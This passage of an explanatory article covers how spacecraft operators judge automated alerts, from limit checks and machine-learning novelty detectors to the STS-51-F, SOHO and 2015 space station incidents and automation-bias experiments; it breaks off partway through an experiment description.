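# Human oversight of AI-assisted spacecraft operations: how operators interpret automated alerts and trend reports

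## How a spacecraft is monitored and what an alert can tell an operator

Spacecraft operations is the work of keeping a spacecraft healthy and productive after launch. An operator is anyone on the ground who monitors or commands a spacecraft, and the flight control team is the group of engineers responsible for its health and its commands. Almost everything they know about the spacecraft comes from housekeeping telemetry, the measurements it sends about its own condition, such as temperatures, battery charge, tank pressures, and whether an instrument is on. Each quantity that engineers track over time in this way is called a parameter.

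A modern spacecraft has far more parameters than a team can watch. Sentinel-3, an Earth-observation mission, has 46,000, according to *Enhancing Machine Learning Analysis of Satellite HKTM* (2025) by Trollope, Van Der Steichel and colleagues, who help fly its satellites at EUMETSAT, the European weather-satellite organisation. The GRACE Follow-On satellites have around 80,000 defined parameters, though they don't transmit all of them continuously, according to *Applying Machine Learning to Routine Satellite Ground Segment Operations* (2023) by Schlag, Schefels and Helmsauer. So software first selects the small part of the data that a person will look at. Much of that software compares readings with fixed limits, but a growing share uses machine learning to compare them with the spacecraft's own past. Someone still has to work out what an alert means and whether to act on it.

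### From the sensor to a command

On a satellite operated by CNES, the French space agency, a heater kept one part of the spacecraft between 16 and 18 °C, and a sensor reported the temperature. The heater line later developed a fault, which Fuertes, Picart and colleagues (2016) describe in *Improving Spacecraft Health Monitoring with Automatic Anomaly Detection Techniques*.

The spacecraft stores its readings in memory until a ground station comes into view. For a satellite in low orbit, each pass over a station lasts several minutes, during which it sends both live and stored readings. The satellite typically samples faster during a pass, and packets lost on the way down leave gaps in the data. An odd stretch of temperature readings may therefore result only from how the data were sampled and transmitted.

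In the control room, software checks each reading against a range that engineers set in advance and raises an out-of-limits alert if the reading falls outside it. Often there are two ranges, one inside the other. On European Space Agency (ESA) missions, crossing the inner, "soft" limit produces a warning, and crossing the outer, "hard" limit produces an error that somebody must deal with (Martínez Heras and Donati, 2014, *Enhanced Telemetry Monitoring with Novelty Detection*). As an illustration, the heater line might have soft limits at 14 and 20 °C and hard limits at 10 and 25 °C. CNES marks its alerts yellow or red, depending on how serious the fault would be and how fast the engineers have to respond.

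Some limits are conditional. An instrument runs at different temperatures on standby and in use, so a single range would either raise alerts throughout standby or be too wide to catch many problems. Policella, Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *Innovating Space Operations with AI*, describe the usual remedy, which is to choose the range based on another parameter, such as the unit's working mode. CNES can also hold back an alert until several consecutive readings are out of range, so that nobody is called in for one stray value.

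The alert gives the engineer only a parameter, a value and the limit it crossed. The engineer can look up the alert's definition and see immediately why it went off, but finding the cause takes more investigation. For the heater line, the engineer would check the power going into the heater, which should jump between 0 and 3.5 W, and whether a colleague had commanded a change. The engineer then decides whether this is an anomaly, meaning a fault or a cause for concern. If the team has seen the anomaly before, it knows how to identify it and may have a procedure to run. Otherwise, the team has to investigate from scratch and devise a plan. If the plan calls for a command, the team sends it during a pass. Engineers sometimes reclassify an anomaly when they understand its cause better, as Qian, DeJong and colleagues (2025) of the Canadian company Calian point out in *Detecting and Classifying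 Spacecraft Anomalies into Operational Categories Using Artificial Intelligence*.

This loop is too slow for emergencies, so the spacecraft has its own onboard protection, which can switch off an overheating unit long before a person on the ground could. The alert in the control room is then about something that has already happened.

### Alerts, morning lists and monthly reports

Trollope and colleagues divide monitoring by how quickly a person or system has to react. On-board protection reacts fastest. In the control room, limit checks run as telemetry arrives, and people respond within minutes to hours. Daily, weekly and monthly reports cover less urgent changes, and quarterly to yearly reviews cover anything that might shorten the mission. These outputs have different readers, and someone who reads one may never open another.

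Out-of-limits alerts go to whoever is on duty or on call. At EUMETSAT, the on-call engineer for Sentinel-3 also gets a report each morning on the previous day's operations, unexpected events and data gaps.

Learned detectors mostly produce lists, which usually arrive the next day or later. At the German Space Operations Center, the detector runs once a day on archived telemetry covering more than 1,000 parameters (Helmsauer, Del Moro and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations*). The engineers responsible for each subsystem, such as power or thermal control, read the results. In 2014, ESA's older tool checked about 2,000 parameters a day on the X-ray telescope XMM-Newton and sorted the results by how likely each was to be new. Flight control engineers read such results daily, in addition to the limit checks, according to ESA's project page *Novelty Detection*.

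Trend reports are slower still, summarising how parameters have changed over weeks, months or years. CNES compiles the daily minimum, mean and maximum for a set of parameters every month, and EUMETSAT produces a monthly report for each subsystem. At both agencies, the spacecraft's manufacturer can read the reports along with the flight control team, which makes sense because the people who built a battery may recognise its ageing better than the people who operate it.

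EUMETSAT's engineers deliberately kept their learned detectors out of the control room, because people who must respond within minutes shouldn't have to sort through unnecessary detections. They also thought a daily list with a steady number of false detections would make the team lose focus, so they chose weekly reports for some parameters and monthly reports for others. If a change begins the day after a weekly report, nobody reads about it for most of a week.

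### What fixed limits miss

The heater line on the CNES satellite failed without an out-of-limits alert on the ground. The team learned of the fault only when the temperature fell below a limit stored on board and the spacecraft reconfigured itself. The engineers then found about a dozen earlier episodes in the telemetry, going back as far as 16 days, in which the temperature had risen and fallen faster than usual without reaching 18 °C. Because the temperature stayed further from its upper limit than it would on a healthy line, the limit check was even less likely to trigger an alert than on a normal day.

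The same satellite had a second fault of this sort. A star tracker, the camera that works out a spacecraft's orientation from the stars, kept restarting for several days until an engineer noticed by chance during maintenance. Nobody had foreseen that failure, so nobody had set a limit for it. In both cases, the monthly report did not show the problem either.

Limit checks can also miss a change in a parameter's average. On Sentinel-3, one parameter stepped down to a lower mean while its minimum and maximum stayed the same. No limit on single readings can catch that, because every reading is still within the parameter's earlier range. Limit checks can miss slow drift too. In 2010, friction began to rise in one of the reaction wheels, the flywheels that turn the spacecraft, on ESA's Venus Express. It climbed to just under its upper limit without crossing it. The engineers noticed because they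 were already monitoring the wheels closely.

Tighter limits would trigger more alerts, and operators already get some that nobody needs. Martínez Heras and Donati give the example of the receiver's gain control, which goes out of limits at the start and end of every pass, triggering two expected alerts. Limits also take work to maintain as the spacecraft ages, and engineers set them for only some parameters.

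A learned detector works from examples instead. In ESA's version, the software divides a parameter's history into periods of fixed length, such as one orbit, and reduces each period to four numbers: average, standard deviation, maximum and minimum. Engineers choose a stretch of history that they consider normal. The software then measures how far a new period's four numbers are from those of the most similar normal periods, allowing more distance where the normal periods are widely scattered. This reveals a step in the average even if the maximum and minimum haven't changed, as well as a temperature that has become too steady.

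Martínez Heras and Donati tried this on a thermostat that failed on XMM-Newton in 2009. The out-of-limits alert came on 13 July. With January to March of that year as the normal period, the detector picked out unusual behaviour two months before the alert. This was a replay of a fault that the team had already documented. It shows that the evidence was in the data by May, but not whether an engineer reading a list of new behaviours at the time would have thought a thermostat worth pursuing.

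In 2016, CNES engineers ran their own detector alongside normal operations on a few dozen parameters and found it too sensitive. The most erratic parameters each produced up to one detection a week, and many detections were false alarms. The software also flagged parameters that behaved differently from their history but did not show what the difference was. Such detectors can catch failures that nobody foresaw, but their alerts are harder to interpret than limit alerts, even though later systems show their users more.

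### New is not the same as wrong

ESA's engineers set out to build an anomaly detector but concluded that they couldn't. The software can only detect behaviour that differs from the data it learned from, whether or not anything is wrong. They therefore called the result novelty detection and left the flight control team to decide whether a novelty was an anomaly. Hudgins (2020) of General Dynamics notes in *Operational Use of Machine Learning for Anomaly Detection* that a lunar eclipse is enough to cause a novelty.

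Operators cannot judge some novelties from telemetry alone. For *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*, Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024) had engineers and machine-learning specialists label years of data from ESA missions. The benchmark treats a reset as a "rare nominal event" if an operator commanded it and as an anomaly if nobody did. The two can look alike in the data, so telling them apart requires the list of commands.

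The share of alerts that concern a real anomaly can vary widely between spacecraft. On one of the two missions in the ESA benchmark, the labels cover 613 rare nominal events, such as manoeuvres and calibrations, and 31 anomalies. If a detector flagged each of these events once and never reacted to noise, fewer than 5% of its alerts would concern an anomaly. On the other mission, with 78 rare nominal events and 118 anomalies, the figure would be 60%. Ageing adds more harmless novelties, because a spacecraft's normal behaviour gradually changes and the detector's training data becomes out of date. This is called domain shift.

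A detector may also treat an anomaly as normal if it has happened several times and those occurrences are in the training data. For known faults, operators can instead write a signature, a stored description that combines events, commands and telemetry patterns.

Developers disagree about whether a harmless novelty is a false positive. Trollope and colleagues insist that it isn't, since the data really do differ from the training set. Helmsauer and colleagues count detections that are mathematically new but operationally irrelevant among their false positives. Both positions are defensible, but the two groups' false-positive rates can't be compared without checking which convention each one used. Helmsauer's convention is closer to the operator's experience, because an alert that leads to no concern takes the same ten minutes to review whether or not the detection was mathematically correct.

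### How often an alert is right

Several terms describe how well alerts match actual anomalies. A false alarm is an alert when there is no anomaly, and the false-alarm rate is the share of checks on healthy parameters that produce one. A miss is an anomaly that raises no alert. The detection rate, called sensitivity or recall in machine learning, is the share of anomalies that do raise an alert. Predictive value, or precision, is the share of alerts that point to a real anomaly. When an alert appears, the operator doesn't yet know whether there is an anomaly, so the relevant measure is predictive value rather than the detection rate.

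An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Software checks 1,000 parameters once a day, or 365,000 checks a year, with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%. Five real anomalies occur that year and the software catches four, a detection rate of 80%.

| Checks in one year | Anomaly | No anomaly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 4 | 1,095 | 1,099 |
| No alert | 1 | 363,900 | 363,901 |
| Total | 5 | 364,995 | 365,000 |

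The predictive value is 4 divided by 1,099, or about 0.36%. The engineers open three false alerts a day and see a real anomaly roughly once every three months. At ten minutes per alert, they spend about 180 hours a year on false alerts.

The 0.3% matches a common threshold, described by Trollope and colleagues, that counts the most extreme 0.3% of the training data as novel. It isn't a measured rate from any spacecraft. Schlag and colleagues use a similar figure as an illustration, supposing one false detection per parameter per year, or 0.27% of daily checks. Over 10,000 parameters, that comes to around 30 false detections a day.

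In general, if *p* is the share of checks that coincide with an anomaly, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

predictive value = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Here *p* is 5 in 365,000, which is so small that the predictive value stays low even with perfect detection. Raising the detection rate to 100% would lift it only from 0.36% to 0.45%. Raising far fewer false alerts would help much more. For half of all alerts to be real, the software could raise only four false alerts a year, or about one per 90,000 checks, which is about 270 times fewer than in the example.

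An alert with a predictive value of 0.36% is still somewhat useful. Before the check, the chance that a given parameter was anomalous that day was 1 in 73,000, and after an alert it is about 1 in 275. The software greatly narrows the search, but nearly all of its alerts are false, so a developer and an operator can easily form opposite opinions of it.

The calculation makes three simplifying assumptions. First, it treats the checks as independent, but real ones are linked. When the cooling of one Sentinel-3 instrument stops, temperatures shift across the whole spacecraft and the speeds of the reaction wheels change. If the average false-alarm rate is still 0.3%, such links don't change the yearly total of false alerts, but they cluster the alerts, so an engineer gets quiet weeks and then fifty detections with a single cause. Second, the calculation allows only one alert per anomaly. In the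 ESA benchmark, one anomaly may consist of several disturbances and affect many parameters. If each of the four anomalies set off ten alerts, the predictive value would rise to 3.5%, even though the software had caught no more anomalies. Third, the calculation uses the same false-alarm rate for every parameter. In real detectors the rate varies, as CNES learned from its erratic parameters.

### How people may respond

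An engineer who closed all 1,099 alerts in the example unread would be right 1,095 times but would miss the four anomalies. Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, has several terms for what can go wrong here.

Alert fatigue is a slower or weaker response to alerts after many earlier ones needed no action. Schlag and colleagues expect false detections to reduce engineers' trust in a detector, and Trollope and colleagues worry that frequently retraining a detector by hand would make a team less sensitive to its output. These are the judgements of experienced people, and neither paper measures the effect. Experiments have measured it in people who monitor other kinds of system.

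Automation bias means following an automated cue instead of checking other available evidence. An engineer shows this bias by accepting a "nominal" label without looking at the plot beneath it, or by preparing a command because the software marked a parameter red. Complacency is the related habit of checking the underlying data too little because one expects the automation to catch problems. It can build up over months in which the automation does catch them.

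Compliance means acting when an alert sounds, and reliance means assuming that all is well when none does. An operator can be high in one and low in the other, for example by responding to every alarm but still checking the raw telemetry when none sounds, or by ignoring alarms and never checking the telemetry. No alert sounded on the CNES satellite when the heater line behaved abnormally on and off for 16 days. The engineers already had the data on the ground but had no particular reason to open it.

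## Three incidents in which controllers had to judge doubtful data

Unlike the engineers on the CNES satellite, flight controllers (NASA's term for the operators in its control rooms) in three other incidents had an alert and had to decide whether to believe it. They had seconds to decide during a Space Shuttle mission in 1985, and could have taken two days with a solar observatory in 1998. On the International Space Station in 2015, the crew had to act at once, but the controllers could then spend hours working out whether the alarm was real.

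None of these systems used machine learning. Sensors, fixed limits and simple rules produced every alert, so the incidents offer evidence about how people interpret alerts but not about how accurate AI is.

### STS-51-F: the shutdown of a healthy engine

The shuttle Challenger lifted off on 29 July 1985. In each of its three main engines, two sensors measured the temperature at the turbine of the high-pressure fuel pump. An overheating pump could make the engine explode faster than a person could react, so the engine's computer would shut the engine down if the temperature passed a limit called the redline. The sensors were very thin platinum wires whose electrical resistance rose with temperature. They had a history of failing in flight, according to *Sensors cited as cause of center engine shutdown on 51-F* (1985), an article in the newspaper of NASA's Johnson Space Center.

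Three and a half minutes after launch, one of the two sensors on the centre engine failed. The computer could distinguish a broken wire from a hot one, within limits, so it discarded that reading and relied on the other sensor. Two minutes and 12 seconds later, the second sensor also failed. Its reading drifted above the redline but stayed low enough to be plausible, so the computer shut down the engine.

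In Houston, Jenny Howard was monitoring the engines and Brian Perry the trajectory. Perry worked out that Challenger could still reach orbit on two engines if it shed some weight. Within 25 seconds of the shutdown, the crew was dumping 4,400 pounds (about 2,000 kg) of fuel. The team had rehearsed a very similar failure three days before launch.

The shutdown also caused the onboard system to inhibit the temperature limits on the other two engines, so that another bad sensor couldn't stop a second engine. But the computers would then no longer stop an engine that really was overheating. Seven minutes into the flight, Challenger was going fast enough to reach a runway in Europe on a single engine, and Howard had the crew switch the limits back on. "We don't want to inhibit (the sensors) unless we really have to," she said afterwards.

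About a minute later, she had to. Challenger had just passed the point at which it could lose another engine, land in Europe and still drop its external fuel tank in a safe place. Seconds later, a sensor on engine 3 failed, and the reading from that engine's other sensor climbed towards the redline. The computer sampled the temperature once a second and needed three readings in a row above the limit before it would act. Howard called "limits to inhibit", and the flight director and the astronaut on the radio relayed the instruction to the crew. Both engines kept running until the planned cutoff, and Challenger reached a lower orbit than intended.

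The controllers had evidence that didn't depend on the temperature sensors. If the centre engine's pump had been running hot, an oxidizer valve should have moved to give the pump more power, and it hadn't moved. The engine's discharge pressures were normal too. The computer also received those pressures but shut the engine down anyway. When the reading from the second sensor on engine 3 began to climb, Howard had already seen three of the six sensors fail while the engines' other readings looked good.

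She also knew that Challenger now needed both engines, which the engine's computer could not take into account. She had switched the same limits on and off within about a minute, and both decisions made sense. At seven minutes, a false shutdown would have meant an unplanned landing in Europe, while a missed overheating could have caused an explosion. A minute later, a false shutdown had become far more dangerous and the sensors less believable.

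Later accounts tend to describe her call more dramatically than NASA did at the time. Spacefacts' *Human Orbital Spaceflights* credits the call with preventing a possible second shutdown that might have led to the loss of the vehicle and crew. In the 1985 article, Tom Holloway, who headed the flight directors' office, said it was very hard to know whether the sensor would really have shut down engine 3, but that the call could have saved the shuttle. Perry said that Challenger always had an acceptable place to land and that the problem was where the tank would fall. When NASA published these remarks, its engineers had only tentatively blamed the sensors and had not yet examined the engine. The mission went well, and after some replanning NASA counted it a success.

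### SOHO: the wrong gyroscope

SOHO, the Solar and Heliospheric Observatory, studies the Sun from a point between it and the Earth. ESA was responsible for the spacecraft's safety, and a NASA contractor, AlliedSignal, ran it from the Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland. The flight control team lost contact with SOHO early on 25 June 1998. The joint NASA/ESA investigation board (1998) found no fault on the spacecraft and attributed the loss to a series of errors on the ground.

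SOHO had three gyroscopes that measured how fast it was rolling about the line to the Sun. If Gyro B measured too fast a roll, the spacecraft put itself into a safe mode, in which it used thrusters and Gyro A to keep facing the Sun. The control computer normally used Gyro C for thruster manoeuvres but switched to Gyro A while recovering from safe mode.

Gyroscopes wear out, so the team had begun stopping them when it didn't need them. An onboard software function was supposed to restart Gyro A whenever safe mode began. On 24 June, the team ran two stored command sequences that contained errors. One stopped Gyro A without enabling the restart function. The other left Gyro B on a sensitive setting, so it reported 20 times the true roll rate. The rest of the incident followed within five and a half hours.

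| Eastern time, 24–25 June | On the spacecraft | On the ground |
|---|---|---|
| 7:16 p.m. | Gyro B's inflated reading triggers safe mode | The team finds and corrects Gyro B's setting but doesn't notice that Gyro A has stopped |
| 10:16 p.m. | The control computer begins to take over, using Gyro A | The team is leading SOHO out of safe mode |
| 10:35 p.m. | Thrusters spin the spacecraft up, and Gyro B correctly triggers safe mode again | The team sees that Gyros A and B disagree and decides that B is faulty |
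| 11:53 p.m. | Gyro B goes off, and with it the protection against fast rolls | The team carries on with the recovery |
| 12:35 a.m. | Thrusters spin the spacecraft up again | The team has no working gyro that would show the roll |
| 12:38 a.m. | SOHO has tilted more than 5° from the Sun, which triggers a third safe mode | |
| 12:43 a.m. | | The team loses telemetry |

The thrusters fired because the computer corrected Gyro A's reading for drift that wasn't there. Even a healthy gyro shows a slight rotation when there is none, and the computer corrects for this drift. Gyro A had stopped, so its reading had no drift in it, and the correction itself looked like a slow roll. The team had loaded a drift value of about 2.8 millionths of a radian per second, which adds up to roughly 0.15° in 15 minutes. At that point, the computer fired the thrusters to cancel a roll that didn't exist, which started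 a real one. Gyro A still showed zero, so the computer kept firing them.

Before the second recovery, the team saw one gyro showing no roll and another showing a changing roll. The manufacturer's engineer and the flight control team's mission manager concluded that Gyro B had failed. They had caught it giving false readings three hours earlier, which may have made it easier to doubt than the other gyro. Standard procedure called for a formal review before declaring such an important component faulty, but nobody convened one.

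The team could have settled the question in several ways. SOHO stored the last three sets of telemetry from before each safe mode, and the operations script required the operators to read them and to confirm that Gyro A was spinning, but they did neither. The Sun sensor's readings were also changing and the thrusters were firing, which was inconsistent with a spacecraft that wasn't rolling. The NASA/ESA board concluded that the team would have prevented the loss by checking, at any time during the emergency, whether Gyro A was spinning.

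Part of the trouble was getting at the data. The original SOHO control room could not easily display stored telemetry, and a 1994 problem report about this was still open. When the first safe mode began, the team was working in a new control room that could display the data, but they didn't call it up before moving back to the old room.

The team did not need to hurry, because the designers had meant safe mode to give it at least 48 hours to work out what was wrong. The team started its first recovery about two hours after SOHO entered safe mode, and its second after 46 minutes. It had taken a similar shortcut in March, which led to another safe mode but no lasting damage. The board thought this had given the team false confidence.

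#### Why the team was wrong about Gyro A

The command sequence that stopped Gyro A was named A_CONFIG_N. Originally, it only returned the gyros to their normal settings after a calibration. In February 1997, the flight control team added an option to stop them, but the person who made the change didn't know the spacecraft well enough to include the command that enabled the restart function. The manufacturer's engineer had warned the team by email, during work on related sequences, that it must enable this function every time it stopped Gyro A. The team told nobody else about the new option and kept the old name. The script was a list of such names, so anyone who skimmed it would have had no reason to think that Gyro A was off.

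The team used the option for the first time on 24 June 1998, though it didn't need to, because the manoeuvre that required the gyros came straight after the calibration. Earlier calibrations had taken place the day before the manoeuvre, but this time a scheduling problem with NASA's Deep Space Network, the antennas that communicate with distant spacecraft, had pushed both into one day.

The core team began a six-day plan that day, with no spare time and no extra staff. NASA's simulator had shown problems with the plan, and engineers were still comparing its results with those of ESA's simulator while the plan was under way. The manufacturer's engineer was working on this comparison, and on a scientist's request about an instrument, when SOHO entered safe mode for the second time. Nobody had found time to analyse the new gyro calibrations.

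The team relied heavily on that engineer and on ESA's technical manager, because its own members didn't know the spacecraft's design well and had little time for training. Neither expert could read the language the team used for its command sequences. AlliedSignal had abolished the post of lead engineer. NASA's operations director spent less than a tenth of their time on SOHO, and the post had changed hands five times, most recently three weeks before the loss. The board found that nobody clearly led the response to emergencies, and that no manager at either agency put the spacecraft's safety ahead of its scientific output.

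The investigation also found that three of the four regulators that let SOHO draw on its batteries had been disconnected for months without anyone noticing. This didn't cause the loss, though it may have shortened how long the team still received telemetry. The board recommended out-of-limits alerts for all critical parameters and, if possible, automatic monitoring of all telemetry. An alert might well have shown the team that the regulators were disconnected or that the gyro had stopped. Another alert about the roll would probably have helped little, since the team already had a correct one and switched off the gyro that produced it.

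SOHO answered a radio signal on 3 August, and its recovery was going well when the board reported at the end of that month, according to ESA's *Recovery of SOHO spacecraft continues successfully as Investigation Board releases final report* (1998). By mid-September, the spacecraft was pointing at the Sun again.

### The space station's ammonia alarm

Water circulates through the American, European and Japanese modules of the space station to cool their equipment. It passes its heat to ammonia, which flows through radiators outside. In the heat exchangers, only a thin sheet of steel separates the two liquids. If the sheet broke, the higher-pressure ammonia would push into the water lines and could burst them. Ammonia in the cabin could kill the crew within seconds, according to NASA's *The International Space Station* (2018), a book by the agency's flight directors.

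The software checks for such a leak indirectly, by monitoring the quantity of liquid in each water loop's accumulator, a small tank that takes up changes in the water's volume. If the measured quantity rises far enough, the software stops the pumps and sounds the alarm. Because the loop is closed, the extra liquid has to be ammonia, provided the measurement is correct.

On 14 January 2015, the reading from one accumulator jumped instantly by 15%, to 55.62%, and set off the alarm. In her log for ESA, the Italian astronaut Samantha Cristoforetti wrote that she saw the red light for ammonia and smelled nothing unusual, but "certainly didn't sniff around much". She put on an oxygen mask and went with three colleagues to the Russian segment, which doesn't contain the heat exchangers. The other two crew members were already there, and the crew closed the hatch.

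A few minutes later, controllers in Houston told the astronauts it was a false alarm. They had looked for other signs of a leak and found none, and the data pointed to a computer fault. That was a reasonable first guess because something usually fails during a shift in mission control, according to NASA, and most failures are minor.

The astronauts had returned and begun putting away the emergency equipment when Houston told them to evacuate again. The controllers had seen pressure rising in the water loop and then a slight rise in cabin pressure, either of which a leak could have caused. They still doubted there was a leak, but they could no longer rule it out. In a statement that morning, quoted in SpaceRef's *International Space Station Alarm Situation Resolved* (2015), NASA said it was "acting conservatively" to protect the crew in the worst case. Russia's space agency, however, announced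 as fact that a toxic substance had escaped into the station's atmosphere, GPS Daily reported.

During the morning, NASA grew more confident that the alarm was false, but it kept the crew in the Russian segment until early afternoon Houston time. Two astronauts wearing masks then went in to test the air and found no ammonia. By then the crew had been on alert for most of a day. *NASA ISS On-Orbit Status 14 January 2015*, a NASA status report republished by Boucher (2015), attributes the alarm to a faulty indication from a computer that relays data from one of the modules. Controllers restarted the computer, and the reading returned to normal. The report doesn't explain the rises in pressure.

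*The January 2015 Repressurization of ISS ATCS Loop B* (Ungar, Rankin and colleagues, 2015) later set out the evidence against a leak that was already in the first reading. Only a large leak could have caused an instant jump, and a large leak of high-pressure ammonia would have filled the accumulator completely instead of raising its level by 15%. The pressure in the water loop should also have changed at the same moment, because the extra liquid would have squeezed the pocket of gas in the accumulator. The pressure rose only later. Someone who knew the system well could follow this argument, but it would have been a lot to ask of a person who might have seconds to put on a mask.

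#### What the false alarm cost

The crew lost a day's work. Controllers stopped one of the station's two main external cooling loops, which left no backup if the other failed. They then had to shut down equipment in four modules before it overheated. Cristoforetti thought they had been lucky with the timing, because an alarm one day earlier would have ruined an experiment she was working on.

Restarting the loop after the false alarm could have caused a real leak. To limit a possible leak, the controllers had lowered the pressure in the ammonia loop, and about 18 litres of vapour had formed in its warmer parts. To refill it, they had to push in liquid ammonia from lines that had cooled to as low as −30 °C. If the cold ammonia had frozen the water in a heat exchanger, the ice could have split the steel sheet, and ammonia could have leaked through once the ice thawed.

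The existing procedure was to add a little ammonia at a time and let it warm up, which would have taken more than ten days. Ungar and colleagues therefore calculated what would happen if cold ammonia reached an exchanger with warm water flowing through it. A detailed computer model put the coldest metal above 15 °C, while a hand calculation put it at 1.8 °C. Both were above freezing, so the team went ahead, and the loop was ready to restart four days after the alarm. The engineers later found that the detailed model had missed the coldest spot because it averaged the temperature over a small piece of metal, so they had been right to check that the plan was safe at the lower figure too.

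### When to obey a doubtful alarm

The second evacuation was a response to a leak that didn't exist, and it was still the right decision. Suppose the controllers think the probability of a real leak is *p*. Let *M* be the harm if the crew stays and the leak is real, and *F* the cost of sheltering if it isn't. If sheltering protects the crew from a real leak, it is the better choice when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or in other words when

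*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If losing the crew is 10,000 times as bad as losing several days of work and cooling, the crew should shelter whenever the probability of a leak is above about 1 in 10,000. That ratio is invented, but the result doesn't depend much on the exact figure. Even the satellite detector in the earlier example, whose alerts were right 0.36% of the time, would exceed this threshold by a factor of about 36. If a miss were only ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 1 in 11, and the operators would do better to ignore the same alert unless they had more evidence.

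| | STS-51-F, engine 3 | SOHO, Gyro B | Space station |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | Seconds | At least 48 hours by design; the team switched off Gyro B after 78 minutes | Seconds for the crew, hours for the controllers once the crew was safe |
| Independent evidence | Valve position and discharge pressures | Stored telemetry, thruster firings, Sun sensor | Loop pressure, cabin pressure, and later air samples |
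| Cost of obeying a false alert | Shutdown of a second healthy engine, with no safe way to drop the tank | Probably a day or two of lost observations | A lost day, days without one cooling loop, and some risk in refilling it |
| Cost of dismissing a true alert | Possible explosion | Loss of the spacecraft | Death of the crew |

As in the space station incident, the SOHO team would have lost little by being cautious, even if Gyro B had turned out to be broken. It could have kept Gyro B on, left the spacecraft in safe mode and investigated why two gyros disagreed. Waiting carried some risk because safe mode depended on Gyro A, which was stopped, but the team had far more time than this check needed. Instead, it dismissed a correct warning and removed a protection because of a single reading from another gyro. This is close to automation bias, although the team was misled by a raw measurement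 rather than an automated assessment.

A general policy of caution would not have helped on the shuttle, because either error could have been disastrous. Inhibiting the limits risked an explosion, and leaving them on risked losing an engine that Challenger needed. Howard had to weigh how likely the sensor was to be wrong against the consequences of a shutdown at that point in the flight.

It also matters whether a team can respond in a way that gains time. Once the space station's crew was behind a closed hatch, the controllers could examine the telemetry without risking six lives if they misjudged it. They stopped a pump and lowered the pressure but did not vent the ammonia into space, which would have crippled the station for a long time. SOHO's safe mode also gave its team time, but the team cut it short twice. Howard had no comparable way to gain time.

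The threshold calculation treats each alarm as a separate decision, but people remember the earlier ones. On 14 January, the crew promptly evacuated a second time, soon after hearing that the first alarm was false. Cristoforetti wrote that the danger felt more real the second time. The crew were trained astronauts, the alarm was a rare one for something that could kill them, and Houston had told them directly to go. An engineer who reviews three false detections every morning has much less reason to take the next one seriously.

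## Experiments on people who monitor with imperfect alerts

In a laboratory, researchers can put many people through the same faults and change only how the alerts behave, which they can't do with a real emergency like SOHO's. Most of the participants have been students at simple flight simulators, who steer with a joystick and watch gauges for trouble. Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on professional spacecraft controllers, and a student with ten seconds to press a button is in a very different position from an engineer with a day to investigate. Some of the findings depend on that difference, though others probably don't.

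### Complacency and competing work

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported what they considered the first empirical evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft on a PC for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine looked for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants were supposed to notice. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

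After about 20 minutes, people whose routine had constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. Some of the constant routines were unreliable, so constancy seems to have mattered as well as the level of reliability. When monitoring was the participants' only task, they detected the failures very efficiently, and changes in the routine's reliability had no effect.

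Flight control engineers nearly always have other work, as SOHO's engineers did during the emergency. An engineer who sets aside an hour for a weekly report is more like the people who only had to monitor, and should do better on this evidence.

However, the participants could see every gauge the routine monitored, while nobody can look through every parameter on a modern spacecraft. An engineer who doesn't open a plot the software didn't flag may be using their time sensibly. Alberdi et al. (2009), who studied alerting systems in health care, warn that the term "over-reliance" can mislead people about why users miss things. Organisations tend to respond with training or new procedures, which don't address all the causes.

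Dependence on automation does not always grow with exposure. Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, had participants monitor several simulated drones and found that they depended less on the automation over time. The work was light but tiring, and the researchers thought declining attention could become a problem in real missions. Participants' state at the time predicted their performance, but lasting personality traits did not, so a manager would probably gain more from checking how people are coping during a shift than from selecting for personality. Parasuraman's participants spent only two hours in total with the automation, whereas an engineer may spend years with one detector.

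### Missed faults and wrong instructions

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a fault because the software didn't announce it. A commission error is following an alert or instruction that other available evidence contradicts.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka measured both with 80 students. In eight trials of just over eight minutes each, the students kept a moving target centred, pressed buttons as they passed waypoints on a map, and responded whenever a gauge went into the red. If a student didn't respond, the gauge went back to normal after ten seconds. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map never were.

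There were 100 events. The aid handled 88 correctly and failed to announce six, and for another six it recommended something that the instruments contradicted. The average scores were:

| What the aid did | Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced the event correctly | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Announced nothing | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
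| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The 6.0 is the total minus the other two scores. It makes sense because students without the aid had no wrong instructions to follow.

The aid improved the students' overall score. They gained about 11 correct responses on the events it announced properly and lost about six on the others. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), which appears to describe the same experiment, states that the students without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true of the six events the aid missed, but the students with the aid did better over all 100 events.

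The total counts every event equally, which would be a poor way to judge a spacecraft monitor. The harm from missing one unforeseen fault, such as the restarting star tracker on the CNES satellite, could outweigh the software's benefit on a hundred routine problems.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing on average that it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still followed an average of nearly four of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. Students who said in a questionnaire afterwards that they felt they could leave the gauges and waypoints to the aid had made more errors of both kinds, but they may partly have been explaining their own mistakes. The aid didn't make the task feel easier or improve their steering.

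#### A second person and a reminder to check

In another experiment, Skitka tested whether a colleague would catch these errors. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and the rest in pairs. One member of each pair steered and pressed the buttons, while the other helped watch the instruments and did two-digit multiplications. Half the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid. The experimenters told some students that they could check the aid against the instruments, told others that they must, and taught the rest about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

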